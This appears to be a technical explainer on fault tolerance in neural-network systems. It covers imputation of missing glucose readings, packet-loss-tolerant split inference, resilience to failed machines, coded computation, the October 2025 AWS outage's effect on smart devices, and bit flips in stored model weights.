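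They measured errors in two ways. The root mean square error (RMSE) compares the estimate with the true value at each moment. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches or compresses time to line up the two curves as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. Suppose the true readings are 100, 100, 160 and 100. A flat estimate of 100 has an RMSE of 30 and a DTW distance of 60. An estimate of 100, 160, 100 and 100, which has the right peak one step too early, has an RMSE of 42 but a DTW distance of 0.

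The table compares linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across the gap, with SAITS, a transformer network that performed best of the learned models. Lower values are better.

| Test | Error, straight line | Error, SAITS | DTW, straight line | DTW, SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable periods, children (30% hidden) | 2.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| One meal, children | 57.6 | 52.2 | 240.6 | 186.5 |
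| One meal, simulated adults | 53.1 | 55.2 | 228.9 | 182.9 |
| Low glucose, simulated adults | 33.8 | 23.3 | 92.5 | 66.4 |

The straight line was better in stable periods and SAITS around low glucose. After meals, SAITS reproduced the shape better in both groups, but its root mean square error was slightly higher in the simulated adults.

A straight line misses a peak because it uses only the readings at the two ends of the gap. If glucose is 110 mg/dL before a meal, 230 after 90 minutes and 120 after four hours, a line from the first reading to the last gives 114 at the peak. In the simulated adults with three hidden meals, the true readings averaged 177 mg/dL, the straight-line estimates 135 and the SAITS estimates 141. The network therefore recovered only 6 of the 42 mg/dL that the straight line missed.

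Around low glucose, the true average was 83 mg/dL, but straight-line interpolation gave 109 and SAITS gave 97. Someone who adjusts a pump using either record could miss the low and leave the next day's insulin dose too high, though the risk is smaller with SAITS.

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues conclude that deep learning is essential around meals and low glucose. Their results support this for SAITS but not for neural networks in general. In the low-glucose test, six of the eight learned models had larger errors than straight-line interpolation. After one meal in the children, with models trained on the same processed data, seven of the eight had larger errors than straight-line interpolation. Four of these models did worse than filling the gap with an average value.

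The stable-period test also favours the straight line because it uses periods in which glucose hardly changed. It also helps the straight line that short gaps in the original recordings had already been filled by linear interpolation, so some of the "true" readings may have been interpolated. A straight line can follow even a rising glucose curve reasonably well for ten minutes, so gap length may explain part of the difference between the stable and after-meal results. The gaps lasted 30 minutes in the stable test and about four hours in the after-meal test.

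The paper's explanation of earlier results, that glucose is usually stable, may be incomplete. Given the errors in the table for children, the straight line would have the lower overall root mean square error only if fewer than about 5% of the hidden readings came from the after-meal test, because squaring gives the large errors after meals much more weight. Random tests may also favour simple methods because they create many short gaps.

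The researchers suggest drawing a straight line across stable gaps and using a neural network only for the others, which would save computation on a pump. But the software has to decide whether a gap is stable without the missing readings. In the meal example, glucose could be steady at 110 before the gap and at 120 after it, so the gap would look stable. Meal and insulin records could help if the user entered them.

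These results are for filling gaps after the data has been collected. Drawing a straight line across a gap requires the reading at its far end, which a live controller does not yet have. The obvious simple rule for live use is to carry the last reading forward, but its error after one meal in the children was 74.7, even higher than the straight line's. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues say they have not yet tested their approach in a diabetes control system.

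### GlucoFM: masks and simulated sensor faults

Another option is to tell the model which readings are missing. *GlucoFM* (Li, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network from Google trained on 109,066 hours of glucose recordings from 477 people. It places each day's readings on a grid of 288 five-minute positions, fills the empty positions, and keeps a mask that identifies the filled values as estimates.

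GlucoFM uses the mask at several steps. It first separates slow changes in glucose from short-term ones by calculating a weighted average of current and past readings. This average includes only measured values, as the masked mean in Google's flood model includes only the weather products that arrived.

Training then hides 50% to 60% of the one-hour blocks in a day, and the network learns to predict their embeddings from the rest. Training weights each block's error by the share of its readings that the sensor measured, so the network learns little from blocks that are mostly estimates.

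During training, the software also imitates four sensor problems:

- slow drift of the readings
- short false drops, like those that occur when someone lies on the sensor and compresses the tissue around it
- readings every 15 minutes instead of every five, as with some other devices
- short disconnections

The mask stays unchanged for drift and false drops because the readings are wrong but still present. For slower sampling and disconnections, the software marks the removed readings as missing. GlucoFM is therefore trained on both faults that are marked in the data and faults that are not.

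Li and colleagues tested the trained network on tasks such as recognising diabetes risk and insulin resistance. Its average score, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, was 58.8 out of 100. The best comparable glucose model scored 54.7, and MantisV2, a general time-series model, scored 56.9. Simulated gaps and slower sampling improved the results more than simulated drift and drops did. Replacing the mask with interpolated values that the network treated as real worsened the results, but adding simulated gaps recovered part of the loss.

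The advantage was less consistent on a Shanghai dataset of Libre recordings with readings every 15 minutes. On insulin resistance, for example, GlucoFM scored 67.0 and an older model scored 69.1. Li and colleagues suggest that their training data contained too few real recordings of this kind. If so, thinning out five-minute recordings did not fully replace data from the Libre.

The GlucoFM paper does not test how the model's accuracy changes when a sensor fails, and it describes the model as a research prototype, not a medical device. The model also predicts glucose after meals, with an average error of 21.9 mg/dL over two hours, but it does not choose insulin doses. A dosing system trained in a similar way would need separate tests on real hypoglycaemia, because a network that learns to ignore short drops as sensor faults might also ignore a real one.

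## Lost packets, failed machines and unreachable servers

A sensor can work normally while its readings never reach the neural network. Computers divide data into packets, small blocks that travel over a network separately. Radio interference can destroy a packet, and a router may discard one when its memory is full. A machine along the route may fail, or the server that runs the neural network may become unreachable. These are usually declared faults, because the receiver can detect that data is missing, but the system still has to respond in time.

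### Why a few lost readings may not matter

In 2019, researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark tested how packet loss affects four common classification algorithms. They deleted packets from the raw input of six datasets, which differed widely in how much redundant information they contained, and varied how bursty the losses were. Accuracy did not fall in proportion to the loss, and the researchers concluded that some packets matter more to a classifier than others.

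Redundant sensors can keep a classifier working through light packet loss, but the protection weakens quickly as losses grow. Suppose three thermometers stand side by side, and a classifier needs a reading from any one of them. If each packet goes missing independently with a probability of 20%, all three go missing only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). This rises to 12.5% at 50% loss and 51% at 80% loss.

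This protection is lost when packets disappear in bursts. If every interruption destroys all three packets, an average loss of 20% leaves the classifier without a reading 20% of the time, 25 times as often as when packets are lost independently. Sending the three readings a few seconds apart, or over different routes, could therefore help more than a small improvement in the average delivery rate.

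### Splitting a neural network between a device and a server

Some IoT systems send partly processed data instead of readings. *A Survey on Collaborative DNN Inference for Edge Intelligence* (Ren, Qu and colleagues, 2022) explains that running a whole neural network on the device can be slow, while sending every image to a distant data centre uses bandwidth, takes time and exposes private pictures. For example, VGG-16, a well-known image-recognition network, has 138 million weights and performs about 15.5 billion operations per image. The survey gives its running time on a mobile device as about 16 seconds. That figure probably comes from much weaker hardware than the phones the survey also lists, which can perform more than 10 trillion operations a second.

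Split inference is a compromise in which the device runs the first layers of the network and sends their output, called activations, to a server that runs the rest. The raw image stays on the device. The server can be in the cloud or nearby, such as in the same factory.

Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto (2021), in *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks*, studied what happens when some of the activations go missing. They used a network similar to VGG-16 that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs and ships. Its convolutional layers form five blocks, and the split can come after any of them:

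| Split after block | Size of the activations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 kB |
| 2 | 32.8 kB |
| 3 | 16.4 kB |
| 4 | 8.2 kB |
| 5 | 2.0 kB |

With an early split, the device does little of the computation but has to send the largest message. A split after the first block sends about 21 times as much data as the photograph, which is only about 3 kB (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). A late split sends less data, but the device has to run nearly all of the convolutional layers.

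### Why resending packets takes so long

In a follow-up study, *Communication-oriented Model Fine-tuning for Packet-loss Resilient Distributed Inference*, Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2021) split the network after the first block and assumed 100-byte packets and a connection of 9 megabits per second. The 65.5 kB of activations then need 656 packets, which take 58 milliseconds to send. If each packet independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance that all arrive is 0.9⁶⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A server that waits for the complete message without requesting missing packets would practically never produce an answer.

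The usual solution is to resend the missing packets. Suppose the server takes 20 milliseconds after each round to report which packets are missing. About 66 packets are missing after the first round and about 7 after the second, and there is a 48% chance that at least one is still missing after the third. The message takes about 105 milliseconds if three rounds are enough and 125 if it needs a fourth.

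Itahara and colleagues calculate the delay more generously, counting only the time spent sending. Without resending, the message takes 58 milliseconds whatever the loss rate. With resending, a packet needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average at a loss rate of p, so the message takes about 65 milliseconds at 10% loss and 117 at 50%. All of these delays are too long for some uses. The researchers give limits of 10 milliseconds for factory automation and 20 for electricity grids, and meeting such limits requires a smaller message as well as no resending.

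### Training for lost packets

The researchers' alternative is to let the server answer with whatever arrives. They prepare the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and enlarges the others to compensate:

value passed on = m · y ÷ (1 − r)

Here y is an activation, r is the dropout rate, and m is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. Suppose four activations are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the next layer adds them to get 20. With r = 0.5, dropout might remove the 4 and the 8. The other two double to 4 and 12, which add up to 16. The sum varies with which activations dropout removes, but it averages 20, so the next layer receives numbers of roughly the usual size. In operation, the server scales up the activations it receives in the same way, using the packet loss rate in place of r.

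Unlike dropout, packet loss removes consecutive activations, 25 at a time for a 100-byte packet with 4 bytes per activation. These may describe neighbouring parts of the image, which makes it hard for the network to infer them from the rest. The device therefore shuffles the activations before packing them, and the server puts those that arrive back in their original positions. A lost packet then leaves 25 scattered gaps, like those in training. Shuffling also spreads out the damage when several packets in a row go missing, but it does not reduce the number of lost values.

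In the first study, the dropout-trained network's accuracy fell by less than 1% at 20% packet loss. When more than 60% of packets were lost, a network trained without dropout lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy, while one trained with 40% dropout lost only a little. In the follow-up, accuracy at 70% packet loss fell by 3.8% after training with 50% dropout and by 5.7% after training with 20% dropout, so the dropout rate does not have to match the packet loss exactly.

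Dropout also made the network about 1% more accurate when every packet arrived, whereas sensor dropout made the transformer in MuViS-C less accurate on intact data. One likely reason is that the 16,384 activations from a single image overlap heavily, so half of them still describe the image fairly completely, which may not be true of half of a wristband's six channels. Very high dropout rates reduce the image network's accuracy too.

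Compression shortens the message but removes some of this overlap. Itahara and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the message to 4 kB, which takes less than 4 milliseconds to send. Quantisation stores each activation less precisely, here with about 2 bits instead of 32. At this message size, it made little difference to accuracy under packet loss. The other method, principal component analysis, replaces the activations with a short list of numbers, the first few of which carry most of the information. At 50% packet loss, it reduced accuracy by 7.0% in the dropout-trained network and by 34.6% in the ordinary one, because losing one of the first numbers does far more damage than losing one of the last.

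The researchers simulated packet loss in software by setting individual activations to zero at random. Dropout does the same thing during training, so the tests favour the method. They do not show how well shuffling works on a real radio link. If the link fails completely for 60 milliseconds, the whole message is lost, and no training can make up for that.

### When a whole machine fails

A neural network can also run across more than two machines, for example a gateway in a building, two intermediate servers and a data centre. Each machine runs some of the layers and passes its output to the next. If one fails, the machines after it receive nothing.

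*Guardians of the Deep Fog* (Yousefpour, Devic and colleagues, 2019) proposed extra connections that skip a machine. Its system, deepFogGuard, sends each machine's output to the next two machines, and a machine that receives two outputs adds them together. If the second machine fails, the third still receives the first machine's output, although this output has gone through fewer layers than usual.

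The researchers measured reliability as an average over all combinations of working and failed machines:

average accuracy = Σ (probability of the combination × accuracy in that combination)

The first test used a network that recognises 12 physical activities from body-worn sensors. In the harshest setting, the three machines that could fail worked 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, so all three worked together only 61% of the time. The extra connections raised average accuracy by almost 16% in that setting, and by about 6% when the machines worked 92% to 98% of the time. In a second test, with six street cameras and eight machines that could fail, even the network without the extra connections stayed above 80% accuracy, because images from other cameras could still reach the data centre.

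During training, however, every machine worked, so the network never had to rely on the extra connections alone. *ResiliNet* (Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) added simulated failures to the training. For each batch of training examples, the software switches off each machine's layers with 10% probability, and the following layers learn to work with the output of the machine before the failed one. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for the same 12 activities. Machine numbers increase from the sensors towards the data centre, which never fails.

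| Failed machines | Share of time | Ordinary network | Extra connections (deepFogGuard) | Extra connections and failure training (ResiliNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| First | 7.0% | 8.0 | 64.4 | 93.3 |
| Second | 3.6% | 8.0 | 22.5 | 95.6 |
| Third | 0.9% | 8.1 | 92.5 | 97.1 |
| First and third | 0.08% | 8.0 | 60.1 | 91.1 |
| First and second | 0.3% | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
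| Second and third | 0.04% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Weighted average | | 86.6 | 92.2 | 97.0 |

Extra connections alone helped little when the second machine failed. With failure training, the network stayed almost as accurate as before. The ordinary network scored about 8% after any failure because the researchers assumed that the system would then guess one of the 12 activities at random. A real system could give no answer instead, so the table exaggerates the harm an ordinary network would do, but not how often it would be unable to answer.

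The advantage of failure training was smaller on photographs. With three machines and the second one down, ResiliNet scored 59.2%, below deepFogGuard's 62.8%. A version of ResiliNet that always keeps the extra connections active scored 75.7%, but it uses more bandwidth even when nothing is wrong. Ordinary ResiliNet activates a connection only after a machine fails, so it needs a way to detect the failure, such as a regular signal from each working machine. Training with too many simulated failures also reduces accuracy. In a different image network, raising the simulated failure rate from 5% to 50% lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8% when no machines failed.

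Both methods fail when two neighbouring machines are down, because the extra connections skip only one machine. This looks rare in the table, which assumes that machines fail independently. If a shared power supply disabled the first and second machines 2% of the time, ResiliNet's average accuracy would fall by nearly two percentage points. The researchers simulated all the failures, so the tests leave out the time a real system needs to detect a failure.

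Later models such as LSM-2 (2025) and Latent Channel Completion (2026) also practise on gaps during training.

### Coded computation

A network with extra connections has to run without the failed machine's work, whereas coded computation recovers that work exactly. *Creating Robust Deep Neural Networks With Coded Distributed Computing for IoT Systems* (Hadidi, Cao and Kim, 2021) applies coded computation to groups of small devices that divide a single layer among themselves.

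Suppose a layer has two inputs, 4 and 5, and two outputs. Device 1 calculates the first output and device 2 the second. A third device uses weights that are the sums of the other two devices' weights:

| Device | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 32 |

If device 2 fails, the receiver recovers the missing result by calculating 32 − 13 = 19, or 32 − 19 = 13 if device 1 fails instead. The third device does no more work than the others, because the developers add up the weights in advance. If all three results arrive, the receiver can also check that the first two add up to the third. A mismatch would reveal a silent fault, but not which device caused it.

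The subtraction must come before the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the first two results are −5 and 13, so the third, their sum, is 8. If device 2 fails, the receiver can recover its result as 8 − (−5) = 13. If device 1 had already replaced −5 with 0, the receiver would calculate 8 − 0 = 8 instead.

One extra device can protect any number of devices that share a layer, as long as only one fails. With N devices, this raises the hardware cost to 1 + 1/N times that of the unprotected system, compared with twice for duplicating every device. A layer shared by ten devices would need 11 devices in total instead of 20.

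The method works only if each device receives all the inputs and calculates some of the outputs. If device 1 instead received only the input 4 and device 2 only the input 5, each would calculate part of each output. A backup device would then need all the weights and all the inputs, so it would have to calculate the whole layer.

Hadidi and colleagues tested the method on up to 12 Raspberry Pi computers connected by Wi-Fi. In one test, five of them ran AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and two shared a large layer. When one of these two failed, the system took tens of seconds to detect the failure and did no useful work in the meantime. The other device then took over the failed device's half of the layer, and the system ran 2.4 times slower. With a sixth device for coded computation, the system continued at full speed.

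The extra device also helps when nothing has failed. In one test, calculating a layer took 50 milliseconds, but at least a third of the results had still not arrived over Wi-Fi after 100 milliseconds. With coded computation, the receiver can stop waiting for the slowest device and calculate that device's result from the others. This improved performance by up to 35%, and the benefit grew with the number of devices.

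In the AlexNet test, the sixth device protected only the shared layer. Devices that run layers on their own still need duplicates. A video-recognition network was given two extra devices in two setups, which differed in how many devices shared its layers. Coding and duplication together protected 67% of the system in one setup and 73% in the other, compared with 44% and 36% for duplication alone.

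### The cloud outage of October 2025

None of these methods helps if a device cannot reach any of the other machines. This happened to many household devices on 20 October 2025, during an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies. The outage did not start in a neural network.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to an error in an address directory. Software finds a server by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. For DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, one program regularly wrote new plans listing the current addresses. Three copies of a second program put these plans into effect. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, they interfered with one another:

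1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The first copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted outdated plans, including the old one that was now in use.

The directory entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia was then empty, so other software could no longer find the database. The deletion also blocked further automatic updates, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m., but the whole disruption lasted about 14.5 hours and ended at 2:20 p.m.

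Much of the delay came from the recovery. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost its registrations with the physical machines and tried to renew them all at once. This took so long that registrations expired before the work was complete, adding to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system. Later, automatic checks classified some healthy servers as faulty because their network settings had not arrived yet. The checks repeatedly removed these servers from service and restored them until engineers switched off part of the automation.

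AWS's support website moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-information system if that system did not respond. The system instead responded with invalid data, a silent fault that the bypass was not designed to handle.

### What happened to the devices

During the outage, users reported that Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa smart speakers had stopped working (OPB, *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, 2025). The outage also affected Eight Sleep's smart beds, which heat or cool the sleeper through a mattress cover (The Star, *Smart beds helped them sleep on a cloud. Then the cloud crashed*, 2025). Some users could not turn off the heat, others could not lower a bed from its sitting position (404 Media, *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*),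 and one woman unplugged her bed.

The heaters and motors in these beds probably still worked, since the company restored their functions as AWS recovered. Users' phones could not control the beds, even from a few centimetres away, because commands had to travel through a data centre.

Eight Sleep began distributing a fallback mode the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). In *Making the Pod outage-proof*, Eight Sleep says the phone app automatically connects to the bed over Bluetooth if the cloud or Wi-Fi is unavailable. Users can then switch the bed on or off, change its temperature, lower the base and turn off alarms. The bed stores its data and sends it to the company's servers when the connection returns.

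Such outages are rare, but AWS has published reports on six major disruptions in its Northern Virginia region between 2017 and 2025. Not all of them will have affected household devices, but a manufacturer whose products depend on that region for ten years should expect several that do. *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026) reports another failure in July 2026, when Alexa stopped connecting to Ring security products.

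### Keeping a smaller model on site

When the server is unreachable, a smart bed can fall back on manual control because its user is there to operate it, but a greenhouse with nobody in it at 02:00 needs an automatic fallback. So does an insulin pump that loses its sensor signal. One option is to keep a small model on the gateway, either a compact neural network or a simple formula, that can produce a forecast without the server. Split inference does not provide this fallback because the device holds only the first layers of the network.

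Suppose the cloud network's two-hour forecasts are usually within 0.5 °C of the true temperature. The gateway's fallback extends the past hour's trend in a straight line and is usually within 2 °C. If the greenhouse has cooled from 9 to 8 °C in that hour, the fallback forecasts 6 °C. The normal rule, which switches the heater on below 5 °C, would leave it off, although the true temperature could fall to 4 °C. The operator should therefore use a higher threshold with the fallback, such as 7 °C. This wastes some fuel on nights that turn out mild but protects the plants.

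The gateway also needs a rule for switching between models. If it waits too long for the server, the heater may start too late. If it switches after a single late reply, an unreliable connection will make it alternate between two models and two thresholds, as AWS's checks kept removing and restoring healthy servers. The gateway could switch to the fallback after three missed replies and return to the cloud network only after ten successful ones.

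A fallback can also depend on the service it is meant to replace. During the AWS outage, some customers in every region could not log in to run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a defect made it look up user groups in Northern Virginia. A greenhouse gateway would have the same weakness if its local model had to check a licence or a password online. The simplest test is to disconnect the gateway from the internet for a night and see whether the heater still works.

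### Storing readings until the connection returns

During an outage, a gateway can save readings in a buffer and send them later, a method called store-and-forward. For simple sensors, this takes little storage. If 200 sensors each produce a 16-byte reading every minute, a 14.5-hour outage leaves 174,000 readings to store, or about 2.8 megabytes. A single camera recording at 2 megabits per second would produce about 13 gigabytes in the same time, so the gateway might have to keep only a few images per minute.

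The backlog takes time to clear because new readings keep arriving:

time to clear = stored readings ÷ (sending rate − rate of new readings)

The 200 sensors produce 3.3 readings a second, so a gateway that can send 100 a second clears the backlog in 30 minutes. If it sends the oldest readings first, the cloud network will have no current temperatures for most of that time. Sending the newest first lets forecasting resume almost immediately, and the older readings then fill the gaps in the past day's data.

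When a large cloud service recovers, thousands of gateways may try to empty their buffers at once and overload it again. AWS's registration system collapsed in a similar way. Engineers can avoid this by making each gateway wait a random time before reconnecting. After the outage, AWS announced that one of its systems would limit incoming work based on the length of its queue.

### Expiry times for readings and commands

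An expiry time stops a system from treating the last value it received as current long after the connection has failed. Each reading includes its time of measurement, and the software marks the reading as missing once it is too old. A neural network trained with masks can then account for the gap, or the gateway can switch to its fallback model.

The right limit depends on how quickly the quantity changes:

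maximum age = largest acceptable error ÷ fastest expected change

If the greenhouse can cool by 3 °C an hour and the forecast can tolerate an error of 0.5 °C, a temperature reading expires after 10 minutes. A soil moisture reading might stay useful for a day. Setting the age limit too short creates unnecessary gaps. For example, a two-minute limit would reject readings that normally take three minutes to arrive.

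The software should check a reading's age when it uses the reading, as well as when the reading arrives. The AWS outage began when a program acted on the result of an earlier check that was no longer correct.

Commands need expiry times too. If the server sends "heater on" at 02:05 and the message reaches the gateway at 14:00, the gateway should ignore it. A command's effect can also expire. The server might switch a heater on for 15 minutes and renew the command every five minutes, so the heater returns to a default setting if the renewals stop. Such a rule could have limited how long a smart bed stayed hot, although the news reports do not explain why the heat remained on. The default has to suit the device, such as no heat for a bed or a fixed minimum temperature for a greenhouse in winter.

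## Bit errors in stored model weights

A gateway that runs its own model during an outage has to store the model's weights, and bit errors can change them. These errors damage the neural network itself, even if its inputs are perfect, whereas in the earlier cases the network usually worked as designed but received bad inputs or none. Almost any pattern of bits is a valid number, so a damaged weight is a silent fault unless the developers add a check.

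### How devices store weights and what changes them

A small device usually keeps its weights in flash memory, which holds data without power, and copies them into faster working memory when it starts. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a device that first looks for weights in a file on a memory card, then in flash, and fills the network with random values if it finds neither. This order makes updates easy, but if a power cut left a half-written file on the card, software that checked only whether the file exists would load it instead of the intact copy in flash. A network with random weights also produces outputs, but they are only guesses.

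A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays can flip a bit when they hit a memory cell. Ageing cells can stick at one value. Designers lower the supply voltage to save power, which also makes cells less reliable. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025) cites measurements showing that the error rate of one type of memory rose exponentially as the voltage fell. Attackers can also flip chosen bits, which does far more harm per flip than random errors do.

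Software bugs can also damage weights. *Orion* (2026), a paper on running language models on Apple's Neural Engine, reports that a bug, rather than deliberate fault injection, wrote garbage values into a weight file. The file then loaded without an error message.

### Why the position of the bit matters

A weight stored as a signed 8-bit integer can range from −128 to 127. Its lowest bit represents 1 and its top bit −128, so flipping one bit changes the weight by 1 to 128 steps, depending on the bit's position.

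A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent e, and 23 hold a fraction f:

value = ±(1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

For 0.5, f is 0 and e is 126. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, which raises e to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

| Stored weight | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer 5 | lowest | 4 |
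| 8-bit integer 5 | top | −123 |
| 32-bit float 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit float 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 32-bit float 0.5 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

If each bit flips with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a network with one million 8-bit integer weights has 1,000,000 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 8 flips on average, one of them in a top bit. With 32-bit floating-point weights, it has 32 flips on average, one of them in a top exponent bit. These are the most damaging flips in each format. The integer flip changes one weight by half of the available range, while the floating-point flip can make one weight larger in magnitude than all the others combined.

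Even a huge weight does not always cause a failure. It has no effect when its input is zero. If the result is negative, the ReLU function replaces it with zero, but a huge positive result passes to the next layer unchanged.

### Random flips in different kinds of network

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, compared networks that store weights as floating-point numbers, integers of 2 to 8 bits, or single bits. They also tested networks made of lookup tables. The tasks were recognising digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting abnormal machine sounds. They flipped stored bits at random in software and ran about 100 trials at each error rate.

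They first calculated how much flips should disturb a single neuron. For B-bit integer weights and rare flips, the average squared error of the neuron's sum is roughly

p × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ²

where p is the probability that a bit flips and the xᵢ are the inputs. The middle factor is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights, which seems to favour low precision strongly. But the formula measures errors in steps. If 4-bit weights cover the same range as 8-bit ones, each step is 16 times larger and its square 256 times larger, which cancels the advantage.

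Binary weights limit how much a bit flip can change a weight. Each weight is either −1 or 1, so a flip changes it by twice its size. In an 8-bit network, most weights are much smaller than the largest, so flipping the top bit can change a weight by many times its original value. Floating-point weights are the most fragile because flipping an exponent bit multiplies the weight instead of adding to it.

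Many integer networks store one scale and one offset per layer to convert integers back into real weights, and a bit flip in either distorts the whole layer. In a layer with 200,000 8-bit weights and 40 bits for the scale and offset, only about one flip in 40,000 hits the scale or offset. Storing both three times and taking the majority value of each bit would add only 80 bits per layer.

A lookup-table network stores the outputs of its units in tables instead of multiplying inputs by weights. A unit with six binary inputs stores 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so flipping one stored bit changes the unit's output for only one combination. The network then counts votes for each class, so a few wrong outputs often do not change the predicted class.

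The measured results followed this order:

| Share of bits flipped | Floating-point networks | Binary networks | Lookup-table networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (10⁻⁵) | start to fail | still usable | no measurable loss |
| 0.1% (10⁻³) | accuracy about 62% lower | near the limit of usefulness | almost no loss |
| 10% | guessing | guessing | accuracy 2% lower |
| 20% | guessing | guessing | accuracy 8% lower |

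Bit position explains why floating-point networks start to fail at a bit error rate near 10⁻⁵. The basic digit network has about 203,000 weights, each with one top exponent bit, so about two of these bits flip on average at that rate. At 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one such flip is 18%.

Bacellar and colleagues also found that wide networks fail at lower error rates. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 stayed robust. They attribute this to errors that add up across many inputs, but it may simply be because the wider network has 16 times as many weights that a bit flip can hit.

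The lookup-table network also benefits from its small size, at 6 kB for the digit task compared with 795 kB for the 32-bit version. But at flip rates of 1% and above, the researchers compared it with convolutional networks, so the results reflect differences in design as well as number format. They acknowledge that lookup tables cannot yet replace large image or language networks on their own.

Low precision does not make each bit flip safer. In *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues injected about 102 million faults into the weights of small digit-recognition networks. Networks that mixed 8-bit weights with 4-bit or 2-bit weights had more critical errors than a purely 8-bit network. The two studies are compatible because a low-precision network has fewer bits to flip, but each bit carries more of the information.

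### Measured error rates

About 13 neutrons reach each square centimetre of the ground every hour. To measure their effect in a reasonable time, researchers put chips in beams about a billion times as intense. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) counted 492 bit flips in a weight memory of 262,144 bits. At ground level, that memory would have one flip in about 2,100 years. One million 8-bit weights in the same type of memory would have one flip in about 70 years and would take about 550 years to reach a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶. Restarting the device would clear the flips by loading fresh weights from flash.

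Natural radiation at ground level is therefore unlikely to cause the error rates at which the simulated networks failed, but a low supply voltage can. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) cites a study in which running memory at 76% of its minimum rated voltage cut the energy per access by 56% but could make more than 10% of bits wrong. Errors can also appear abruptly. In *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2025), a radio-processing chip without a neural network ran correctly from 1.0 volts down to about 0.81, using 36% less power. At 0.80 volts, the share of wrong bits in its output rose from 4% to almost 70%.

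Radiation still matters for large fleets and dangerous machines, partly because it affects more than the weights. In *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for neural networks, while it controlled simulated robots. Scaled to ground level, the error rate was up to 176 per billion hours, with 114 silent errors and 62 crashes. At that rate, one chip would have an error about every 650 years, but a fleet of a million would have one about every six hours. The limit for safety-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles is 10 per billion hours. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) gives a limit of 100 for brake lights and active suspension.

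How much harm an error does depends on the task. In *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications*, most neutron-induced errors in the same type of chip changed the output only slightly and left the image classification unchanged. In the robot tests, most errors made the robot fail. A classifier can tolerate small changes as long as the right class still scores highest, but one bad step may make a robot fall.

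Beam tests also produce failures that do not appear in simulations of weight flips. In two of the six four-hour runs by Nijsink and colleagues, accuracy dropped suddenly, probably because of faults outside the weight memory. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, put a whole circuit board in a proton beam while it repeatedly classified ten images. In one sequence, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled 39 in a row "bird", although none showed a bird. The program kept running at normal speed, and the system log, a memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual.

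A monitor that checks only whether a program is running would miss this failure, so Memon and colleagues recommend checking the network's outputs. A device could regularly classify a stored image with a known correct answer. This would catch a network that always outputs "bird", but not a bit flip that affects only other images.

All these rates come from beam tests and laboratory measurements. A field study would have to compare the weights in thousands of working devices with the originals, and record each device's age, temperature and supply voltage.

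### Checksums and clean copies

A checksum is a short number calculated from all the weights. Changing even one bit almost always changes it, so a device can use it to detect damage:

1. Before release, the developers calculate the checksum and store it with the weights.
2. When the device starts, it calculates the checksum again from the stored weights.
3. If the two numbers differ, the device discards the weights and loads a second copy.
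4. If the second copy is also damaged, the device downloads a new one or enters a fallback mode.

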